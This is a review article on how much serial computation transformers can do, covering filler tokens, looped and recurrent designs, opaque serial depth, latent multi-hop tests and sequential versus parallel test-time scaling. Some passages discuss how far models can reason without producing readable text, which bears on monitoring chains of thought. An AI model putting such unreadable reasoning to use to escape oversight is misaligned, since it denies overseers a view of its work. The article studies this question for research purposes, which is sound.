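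Filler tokens can still help with problems that involve checking many combinations at once. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that models learned to solve such problems only with filler. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also finds that filler tokens add computational power, though less than written reasoning does. Amiri and colleagues proved that solving parity under hard attention with dots alone would require the number of dots to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length.

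He and colleagues proved a related result about models that have already written their reasoning. If one replaces the chain with filler, the model computes its answer in a fixed number of passes and can do no better than a shallow circuit. In their rearrangement task, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1 in 60 expected from guessing. The theorem explains this drop only for long sequences. Accuracy also fell to chance on sequences of eight moves. A network of that depth can learn to follow eight moves in one pass, so these models had never learned to work without the chain.

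Looping a block of layers adds depth, unlike adding filler. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has eight distinct layers and repeats four of them, typically 32 times, which makes it about 132 layers deep. Its results on reasoning tests improved with more loops, up to the point where it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. The same year, Zhu and colleagues trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens and reported results similar to ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters.

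Running a model with 2.6 billion parameters through four loops takes about as many operations as running one with 10 billion parameters once, so these gains do not show that depth is better than total compute. Looping clearly saves memory, but the comparison gives much less evidence about whether it saves computation.

Looping is also easy to add. Mozer and colleagues list several methods from 2025 and 2026 that repeat the layers of a trained model without further training. But they point out that loops only make the stack of layers taller, so a long enough series of changes will still need more layers than the stack has.

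### Hidden recurrence and its cost in training

A model can also feed the output of its top layer directly into the bottom layer at the next step, without choosing a word. This passes on thousands of numbers instead of 17 bits. Hao and colleagues tested this with Coconut, a version of the small language model GPT-2. On school mathematics problems, it did worse than written reasoning, getting 34% right compared with 43%, but better than answering directly, which got 17%. On a logic task that required planning ahead, it got 97%, compared with 78% for written reasoning. The theorem by He and colleagues applies here too, so on long enough inputs, a model that takes a fixed number of hidden steps is as limited as one that makes a single pass.

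The table compares the longest chain of layers in each design. The example has 100 layers and 10,000 tokens.

| Design | Longest chain | In the example | Can training process a whole text at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, with or without filler | Layers | 100 | Yes |
| Block looped 10 times | Layers × loops | 1,000 | Yes, but each training step takes about 10 times as long |
| Nonlinear recurrence within each layer | Layers + tokens | 10,100 | No |
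| Top layer feeds the bottom layer | Layers × tokens | 1,000,000 | No |
| Written reasoning | Layers × tokens | 1,000,000 | Yes, if the reasoning is already in the text |

Written reasoning has an unusual advantage in training because its tokens can be processed in parallel. When a model learns from worked solutions, every token of the reasoning is already in the text, so the training program can feed in all 10,000 tokens together and have the model predict each one from those before it. Each training pass is then about 100 layers deep, while the finished model can use a million layers in sequence when it writes 10,000 tokens. A hidden state carried from token to token is not in the text, so the program has to compute it one token at a time, and a large data centre can only process more texts at once. Written reasoning loses this advantage in reinforcement learning, where the model must write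 its own reasoning before the program can score it.

Mozer and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the sequential computation that hidden recurrence requires, for example by training an ordinary transformer first and adding the recurrence only in a later stage, or by passing the state on once per sentence instead of once per token. With the second method, a text of 10,000 tokens in 500 sentences needs 500 sequential passes. They consider written reasoning a wasteful way to keep track of simple facts, such as how two characters in a book are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see a reason to keep it, because people can read it to check how a model reached its answer, while hidden recurrence would allow long reasoning that nobody can read.

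## How much trained models do in one pass

The limits on fixed-depth networks apply to sufficiently long inputs, but real models mostly answer questions of ordinary length and have dozens of layers. That may be all the depth they need, or they may have learned to use only a little of it. Researchers have studied this by calculating how deep a single pass can be and by making models answer without writing any reasoning first.

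### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated what they call opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can carry out without producing anything readable along the way. An ordinary language model produces a readable token after every pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass, however much it writes.

Formally, this is the depth of the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function. Without the limit on size, a giant table of answers would make every model shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, including the network's own program. Multiplying two numbers or applying a simple function to one number adds 1 to the depth, and adding up n numbers in a tree adds log₂ n, rounded up. By this count, the program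 of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a function, which contributes 2. The second also has to add four numbers, so it contributes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which contributes 3.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that automates this count. Its figures are about 28% higher than their hand calculations, such as the 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, because it misses some ways to combine operations.

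| Model | Layers | Calculated depth | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 5,728 | 220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 7,958 | 234 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 11,268 | 235 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 14,856 | 240 |
| Mixture of experts, 91B | 28 | 4,096 | 146 |

The model in the last row is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many small networks in each layer. It uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters per token, about as many as Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, but much of the difference comes from the number of layers. Per layer, Gemma is only 1.6 times as deep, and it has extra normalization steps unrelated to experts.

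The absolute numbers depend on what counts as one operation. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* allows any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, which reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 (by hand) to 1,954. For an ordinary transformer, the nonprofit gives a rough formula, with the logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ tokens + 17)

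For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and texts of up to 2,048 tokens, this gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or about 8,000. No open model that reasons in writing has since exceeded 17,000. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will double only every three to four years.

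Recurrent designs vary widely in how much depth they add. Mamba, whose updates are linear, adds only a moderate amount. Kimi-K3 uses a more elaborate linear recurrence and has more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. Looping and hidden reasoning steps can add far more, because they multiply the depth.

A high count can also be misleading. About 12,200 of the steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from a routine that repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the measure. Without the routine, the longest path is 25% shorter.

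OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, but its chief scientist described the depth of its frontier models as "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood Research thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. Even a threefold increase is small compared with the serial depth a model gains by writing a few hundred tokens.

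### Benchmarks with and without reasoning

These figures are upper bounds and do not measure how much of the depth a model uses. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same questions with and without reasoning. With reasoning, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of it. Without it, they had to answer within 32 tokens, or 64 for competition mathematics and 256 for code. Kurtulush also assigned each benchmark to a complexity class. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with reasoning.

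| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | P-complete | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | TC0 | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | L | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

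Reasoning added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and less than 5 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Kurtulush had expected reasoning to lower the multiple-choice scores somewhat, but found that it didn't. However, the scores on ARC left little room to improve, and the models may have seen the questions in training. A review by Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 100 papers. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

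Reasoning clearly hurt performance only once, lowering the smallest model's HumanEval score by 29 points. Kurtulush cannot explain this. The model could write the program directly within its 256 tokens, so the test compared coding immediately with explaining first, which is weak evidence about depth. The coding results also look unreliable. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and a breakdown of its scores by depth implies an average of about 16%, not 62%.

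Without reasoning, the larger Qwen model solved 54% of the GSM8K problems whose worked solutions had one step of calculation, 54% of those with two or three steps, 18% of those with four to six, and 7% of the few with seven or more. With reasoning, it solved more than 91% in every group. The sudden drop after three steps looks more like a limit on the number of steps than an accumulation of errors, which should have lowered accuracy between one step and three as well. However, only 48 problems had a single step, and longer problems may be harder in other ways. Reasoning still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points after the names and numbers in the problems were changed, so the models had not just memorized the answers.

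But a model that writes 2,000 tokens also performs far more operations than one that writes 32. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of total compute.

### Can a benchmark be P-complete?

Complexity classes are about inputs of growing size, but a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. A circuit of fixed depth could store the answers to all 800 questions that Kurtulush took from GSM8K. A fixed number of layers is also enough in principle to solve the problems without memorizing answers, because GSM8K problems take no more than eight steps.

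Kurtulush's label of P-complete for GSM8K would be doubtful even if the problems could grow. Kurtulush chose it because each calculation uses the result of the one before, but a program can follow such a chain while remembering only the latest result and its place in the chain. As long as the numbers stay small, this puts the problem in L. Kurtulush assigns HumanEval to L for "pointer chasing", which is almost the same computation.

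Kurtulush had another model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, classify individual questions to check the type of computation assigned to each benchmark. Its classifications matched the assigned type for 96% of GSM8K questions, but only 4% of HumanEval questions and 1.5% of ARC questions. The theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that inspired the study doesn't apply to prompts of the lengths tested. By Kurtulush's calculation, it guarantees failure in these models only for prompts whose token count has more than 10³⁴ digits.

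The class labels therefore add nothing to the finding. The breakdown by number of steps is useful evidence without them.

### Chaining facts

A two-hop question requires a model to recall one fact and use it to recall another. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Questions of this kind let researchers vary the number of dependent steps while keeping each step easy.

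Shortcuts can make such tests unreliable. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "the United States" because the name and the country often appear together, without working out the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

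In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, linked unrelated facts so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He made models answer immediately, or in some tests after filler that counted from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
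| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, got only 10% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and got 97% of the questions right when it could reason in writing, so the difficulty lies in combining the facts. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, and puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated its scores at a bit less than 10%.)

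If Gemini made each link between two facts correctly 60% of the time, it would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. It would get about 22% of four-hop questions right, but every model scored at or near chance on those. As with GSM8K, accuracy fell faster than it would from accumulated errors alone.

Greenblatt also compared chaining facts with adding them. Both take about as many lookups, but a model can do the lookups for a sum in parallel. Models did better on the sums, though by less than Greenblatt expected. One extra dependent step made a much larger difference. Opus 4.5 could add two facts, such as the age at which Euler died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, 86% of the time. When asked for the element whose atomic number was such a sum, it was right 7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Since the last lookup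 is easy by itself, these results are better evidence of a limit on depth than the benchmark scores are.

### Filler and repeated questions

Filler gives a model more operations without more depth, so it can help separate their effects. Greenblatt had earlier tested the effect of filler on 907 competition problems, most of them at middle-school level. Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it had to answer immediately. With a count to 300 as filler, it solved 51%, and repeating the problem worked about equally well. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 91%. Filler closed about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning first. Very long filler did not close the rest and often made results worse.

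The comparison favours depth, but it is not entirely fair, because laboratories train models extensively to use written reasoning and probably hardly at all to use filler. The content of the filler made little difference. Rows of dots gave 50% and meaningless Latin gave 51%, and the gain remained when models were told that the filler was a distraction.

Greenblatt also estimated how hard a problem Opus 4.5 could solve without reasoning. With each problem stated five times in the prompt, it solved about half of those that would take three to four minutes for a typical qualifier for the AIME, a US high-school math competition. These times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them itself. Among models that benefited from repetition, repeating the problem let them handle problems that take people about 1.3 times as long to solve.

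These tests need obscure problems. On past AIME papers and the MATH benchmark, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without reasoning, whether the problems were easy or hard, so it had probably memorized many answers. It can also be difficult to stop a model from reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, Opus 4.5 reasoned in long comments inside a Python tool even with its thinking turned off.

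When filler helps with a problem that has to be solved in order, the model may be working out the second step for several possible results of the first, then selecting the one it needs. This takes more width but less depth, as with the larger tables in the cup problem. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler unless researchers trained them to use it. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the oldest model that did better when Greenblatt repeated the problem.

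### Keeping track of a situation

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are about a year old, and newer models may chain more facts, just as these two did better than GPT-4. But Mozer and colleagues argue that the design itself is a problem, because conclusions cannot pass back to earlier layers.

Lepori and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B a story in which Fred takes a day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. In the lower layers, the model's representation of "bank" mixed the two meanings, and only the higher layers resolved it to a river bank. When the model was then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, its lower layers still associated "bank" with money, and it tended to answer yes. A chain of only two inferences caused this error in a model with 42 layers.

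Other failures have less to do with depth. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3's fast version to think of a number and tell them whether it was higher or lower than their guesses. Its answers put the number below 41 and then above 70. The version that reasons in writing chose 42, but when they guessed 42, its answer was to go lower. The number was in the model's own text, so it needed only one lookup and one comparison to answer correctly. Mozer and colleagues also note that newer models make the mistake about the bank much less often.

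### Too few layers or too little practice?

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the necessary facts as tables in the prompt, so it only had to look them up. With the question and tables repeated several times, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. A single pass can therefore do at least four dependent lookups. The failures on four-hop questions from memory must have another cause, such as how many layers it takes to recall a fact or which layers store it.

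*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) provides similar evidence from training several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they had learned before this training. Both kinds of question have two steps, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the second lookup has to happen in a higher layer than the first. If training stores a new fact only in the lower layers, the computation has already passed those layers when the second lookup happens. If so, more varied training might help as much as more layers.

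Progress since GPT-4 also suggests that training matters. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 10% to 60% while the depth of open models barely changed. Google has not published the depth of Gemini 3 Pro, but extra layers are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

But practice at answering directly does not always close the gap. Kurtulush cites an early experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the answer. A larger model with more practice might do better on problems of up to eight steps. For chains of hundreds of steps with no shortcut, the number of layers would limit the model however well it was trained.

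## Longer reasoning or more attempts

A model with 80,000 tokens to spend on a question can write one chain of 80,000 tokens, or it can write eight separate chains of 10,000 and choose among eight answers. Researchers call the first sequential scaling and the second parallel scaling. In a model with 100 layers, the long chain passes through 8 million layers in a row, while each short one passes through 1 million. The number of tokens is the same, so the choice comes close to a direct test of depth against total compute. (It is not an exact test, because every new token attends to all the earlier ones, which makes the late tokens of a long chain more expensive.)

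### How far repeated attempts go

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage is the probability that at least one of a given number of attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.001, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600 attempts. If p is one in a million, reaching the same probabilities takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

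Such small probabilities arise easily in long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps and the model guesses between two options at each, about one attempt in a million succeeds. A model that can check each guess before moving on needs at most 40 guesses in total. The number of independent attempts needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the length of a single chain grows only in proportion, provided the model detects its mistakes.

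Researchers were studying repeated attempts before reasoning models became common. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma 2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

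The second result is less impressive than it looks. If every contest problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The model's few successes must have been concentrated on a small number of problems, and its chance on most of the others was far lower. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes from studies of this kind that once the easy problems have been solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more compute. It recommends putting more compute into individual answers.

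### Choosing among the attempts

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs one answer. For formal proofs, a proof checker can find the right attempt, so coverage and accuracy are the same. For ordinary mathematics questions, they can be very different. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 with Llama 3 8B on the MATH benchmark, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of their best method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

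One method, majority voting, picks the most common final answer. It works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over three attempts is right 65% of the time, and over 101 attempts it is right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time with three attempts and 2% with 101. Voting favors the answer the model already gives most often, so it cannot pick out a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. It also needs answers that repeat exactly, which essays and programs rarely do.

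A verifier that makes mistakes also limits accuracy. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted answer is right about 9% of the time. More attempts do not raise this percentage, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Real tests make mistakes too. In the contest set that Brown and colleagues used, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the set listed as correct.

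Extra attempts can even do harm if the method of choosing among them is poor. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive reasoning models each write three programs for each of 100 contest problems. At least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases. Choosing by running the programs on the examples in the problem statement gave a right one in 453 cases. When the model judged its own three programs, it submitted a right one in only 376 cases, which was worse than writing a single program. Much of the loss occurred because the model often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first program in those cases raised the total to 437.

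### Revising an answer

A model can try to improve its existing answer instead of starting again. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its earlier attempts and tested it on 500 MATH problems. For the same number of answers, revising in sequence did slightly better than answering independently, whether the final answer was chosen by vote or by a trained verifier.

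Snell and colleagues found that the best mix of revisions and separate attempts depended on a problem's difficulty, which they measured by how often the model solved it. With 128 answers per problem, the model did best on easy problems when each answer revised the one before, and on harder problems when it ran several chains of revisions in parallel. They suggest that revision improves an answer that is already on the right track, while separate attempts can find a different approach. By matching the mix to the difficulty, they needed as few as 64 answers to do as well as 256 independent ones. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. On the hardest problems, extra compute of either kind helped very little.

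Revision can also damage a right answer. In a simple version of the procedure, the PaLM model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the net effect. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d

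This is positive only if p is below r/(r + d). A model that corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 38% of its right ones to wrong ones improves only if its initial accuracy is below about 34%. If it keeps revising at the same rates, its accuracy settles at about 34% wherever it started, so a longer chain adds serial depth without improving accuracy. Snell and colleagues avoided most of the lost accuracy by choosing an answer from the whole sequence of revisions instead of taking the last one.

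### One long chain or exponentially many short ones

On some problems, though, no practical number of short attempts can replace a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a puzzle from two separate road networks. The model gets a list of roads in random order, a starting town and two possible destinations, one in each network, and must identify which destination can be reached from that town. Each network is a row of junctions. A short road and a long road connect each junction to the next, and most junctions also have a dead end.

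A model that cannot look ahead has to guess at each junction. With three roads to choose from at the start and four at each later junction, it follows the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) in a network with d levels. That is 1 in 768 for five levels and about 1 in 786,000 for ten. A model that explores and turns back at dead ends needs a chain whose length grows only in proportion to d.

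Small transformers behaved as this calculation predicts. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained some on shortest routes and others on complete explorations, including wrong turns. On five-level networks, the exploration-trained models always found a valid route, while the shortest-route models never did when they wrote their single most probable answer. When the shortest-route models made repeated attempts on three-level networks, their success rate closely followed the formula for guessing. For the exploration-trained models, full-length chains worked better than a larger number of shortened chains at every total number of tokens.

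Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a simpler version. They needed about 1,000 tokens before they did noticeably better than chance. Voting could not help below that length, because combining random guesses does no better than chance. Once the chains were long enough, adding attempts became more efficient than adding length.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved two results about such problems. The first is that, if TC0 does not contain all of the class L, a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length does hardly better than chance on large graphs, because the chains and the vote together still form a circuit in TC0. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the problem. The second result uses a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one town. If the two networks are simple roads with L links each,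 any attempt that looks up at most (L − 2)/2 towns is right exactly half the time. For a version of the junction networks, it takes exponentially many votes to make up for chains that are somewhat too short. The model assumes that transformers explore graphs this way, which the experiments support but nobody has proved.

Even so, the puzzle is not inherently serial, because a parallel machine can solve it in about log n rounds by joining partial routes into longer ones. Independent attempts share no partial results, so each must find the whole route. The exponential gap is therefore evidence that separate attempts are a weak form of parallelism, not that the task needs a long chain.

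### When extra length stops helping

In 2025, researchers found simple ways to control how long a model reasons. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes one of them, budget forcing, which was used with a model called s1. If the model is about to stop too early, the program blocks the marker that ends its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". If the reasoning runs too long, the program inserts the marker and prompts the model for an answer. Making s1 continue up to six times raised its accuracy, but the gains eventually stopped. The same year, Aggarwal and Welleck used reinforcement learning to train a model, L1, to keep its reasoning to a length stated in the prompt.

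Liu and colleagues cite both models in support of the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. But a longer chain also uses more total compute, so a rising curve does not show whether the chain's length or the total compute matters. The s1 work did include a comparison with voting among up to 64 answers, but those answers came from the model s1 started from, before its reasoning training. The two sides therefore differed in training as well as in how they used their tokens.

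Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write several lines of reasoning at once and then combine them into an answer. They kept the total number of tokens across all lines of reasoning fixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with the original model in the first row.

| Paths | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
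|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 30.2 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| 8 | 7.9 | 22.3 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 48.1 |

A single path gained nothing after 32,000 tokens, while eight paths were still improving at 128,000. With 8,000 tokens, however, eight paths did much worse than one, because 1,000 tokens each is too little to solve an AIME problem. Every row has its highest score where each path gets 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. As in the road puzzle, extra chains are useful only once each chain is long enough.

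Wen and colleagues attribute the plateau to "tunnel vision", in which early mistakes commit the model to a bad approach. When they made the model continue from the opening of one of its own failed attempts, longer openings led to worse results. The plateau may also occur because the token limits were only maximums. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens doesn't help a model that finishes after 20,000.

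Other models show a similar plateau. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and found that repeated revision improved the accuracy of one, which was trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, only up to about 10,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts raised both models' coverage much more than repeated revisions did.

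Extra reasoning can also lower accuracy. Many commercial models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Yang and colleagues cite a study of AI agents by Kapoor and colleagues, in which higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in simulated apps when it worked normally, but 55 when it also reviewed its progress after every two steps. A bad revision is especially harmful in such tasks because the model may already have sent a message or deleted a file.

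### Models that branch and merge

Voting uses only the final answers and discards anything else the attempts found. A model that reads all its attempts before answering could in principle do better. ParaThinker does this, but its advantage over voting seems to shrink in larger models. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, with eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens each, the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 63.2%, against 60.4% for voting. The version with 7 billion scored 77.0%, against 76.4%. Most of the improvement over a single path came from having more attempts rather than from how they were combined.

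Later systems decide when to branch. Parallel-R1, from 2025, learned this through reinforcement learning. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for branching. A problem may have independent parts that the model needs to solve, such as two distances in a geometry problem, or it may have several possible approaches, of which only one needs to work. To make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, for example, a model might try (9 + 9 − 10) × 6, which gives 48, and 9 × 10 / 6 + 9, which gives 24. The two attempts are independent, but an ordinary model writes them one after the other.

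Zhang and colleagues found that most of the steps that could run in parallel were attempts of this second kind. These attempts made up 65.5% of such steps for DeepSeek-V4 on a sample of 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Much of a long chain of thought is therefore a search written out in sequence, so the chain's length is a poor measure of the serial depth the problem needs.

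They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to run both kinds of branches at the same time. The table shows average results on the 2024 AIME.

| Problems | Tokens written | Longest path | Time in sequence | Time in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 easy | 21,300 | 12,500 | 304 seconds | 188 seconds |
| 11 medium | 36,800 | 21,200 | 465 seconds | 336 seconds |
| 6 hard | 50,300 | 29,000 | 716 seconds | 487 seconds |

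Dividing the total number of tokens by the number on the longest path gives the parallelism of the reasoning (W/D), which is about 1.7 at every level of difficulty. This model's reasoning can therefore finish at most about 1.7 times faster than if it wrote everything in sequence, however many chips run the branches. The measured speedup was between 1.4 and 1.6. Better training might let the model do more of the work in parallel, but so far most of the tokens are still on the longest path.

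Zhang and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that limit depth and let width vary. When the longest path could have at most 2,048 tokens, the model scored 16.8% on the same AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 34.7% after training with a strong reward for splitting problems into parts. Training with a quarter of that reward gave no gain at this length, which suggests that the gain came from branching. Extra width helped less when the model was allowed more depth. With a limit of 24,576 tokens, training with the strong reward raised the score only from 70.2% to 75.7%.

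Several other methods try to reduce wasted work. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) starts with one chain and branches from a point partway through it. This gave about the same accuracy as branching from the start, with 7% to 30% fewer tokens and 38% to 57% less running time. *ParaTempo* (2026) tracks whether each branch's answer has settled to decide which branches to drop and which to split. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) pauses the branches at regular intervals to pool their findings, which addresses the weakness of independent attempts in the road puzzle.

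*Second Thought* (2026) points out that a model merging its branches usually has to wait for the slowest one. ParaThinker avoids this by stopping every path as soon as one finishes. With eight paths, this was also more accurate than waiting for all of them (48.1% compared with 42.5%).

AI companies already sell parallel reasoning. Google introduced Gemini Deep Think in 2025 as a mode that explores several lines of thought at once, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 Pro, released the same year, used parallel compute when answering. In their announcements, the companies did not say how many branches these systems run or how they combine them, so readers cannot tell whether a better score in one of these modes came from more branches, longer branches or more total compute.

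### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time?

Which method is better also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested s1.1, a later version of s1 with 32 billion parameters, on 500 competition problems. To reach 83.3% accuracy, the model needed about 2,500 tokens in a single chain or about 22,000 in parallel chains with a vote, but the parallel chains got there 1.6 times sooner.

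Going from one chain to 16 raised accuracy by nearly ten points and took almost no extra time. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, but a single reading can serve several chains. This relies on the chip having spare capacity. In a busy data centre, other users' questions would share the same reading of the weights, and generating nine times as many tokens would take up capacity that those users could have had.

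The result also depends on training. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special training in long reasoning, gained little from longer chains, and parallel attempts were better for it in both tokens and time. A comparison that uses one model may therefore mostly reflect how that model was trained.

Image generation shows a similar tradeoff between efficiency and speed. *UniT* (2026) reports that a model did as well by making four images in sequence, refining the picture as it went, as by choosing the best of ten independent images. The sequence used less compute, but the ten independent images could be made at the same time.

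Yang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison uses recent models and counts the cost of both writing and choosing answers. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one attempt, 48 after one round of criticism and revision, and 52 when it wrote three answers and judged them itself. The three-answer method cost about 18 cents per problem, and revision cost about 10. Two attempts cost as much as revision and solved 47, though a vote between two answers cannot improve on the first. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with a single attempt for about 10 cents, so using it was a better use of the money than revision or more attempts with DeepSeek.

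These studies suggest that longer chains help most when each step uses the previous step's result and the model can recognize its mistakes, as in a long calculation or a search through a road network. More attempts help most when a problem has many possible approaches and a quick way to check answers, as in programming and formal proof. Many real tasks need both. For example, several attempts at a program are useful only once each attempt can be long enough to work.

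Most comparisons change the total compute and the length of the chain together, so none of this settles how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from depth. Turning up an effort setting changes both, and so does comparing answers with and without written reasoning, as Kurtulush did. Yang and colleagues list 11 earlier controlled studies, which set budgets in samples, model calls, tokens, operations or dollars, but not in elapsed time.

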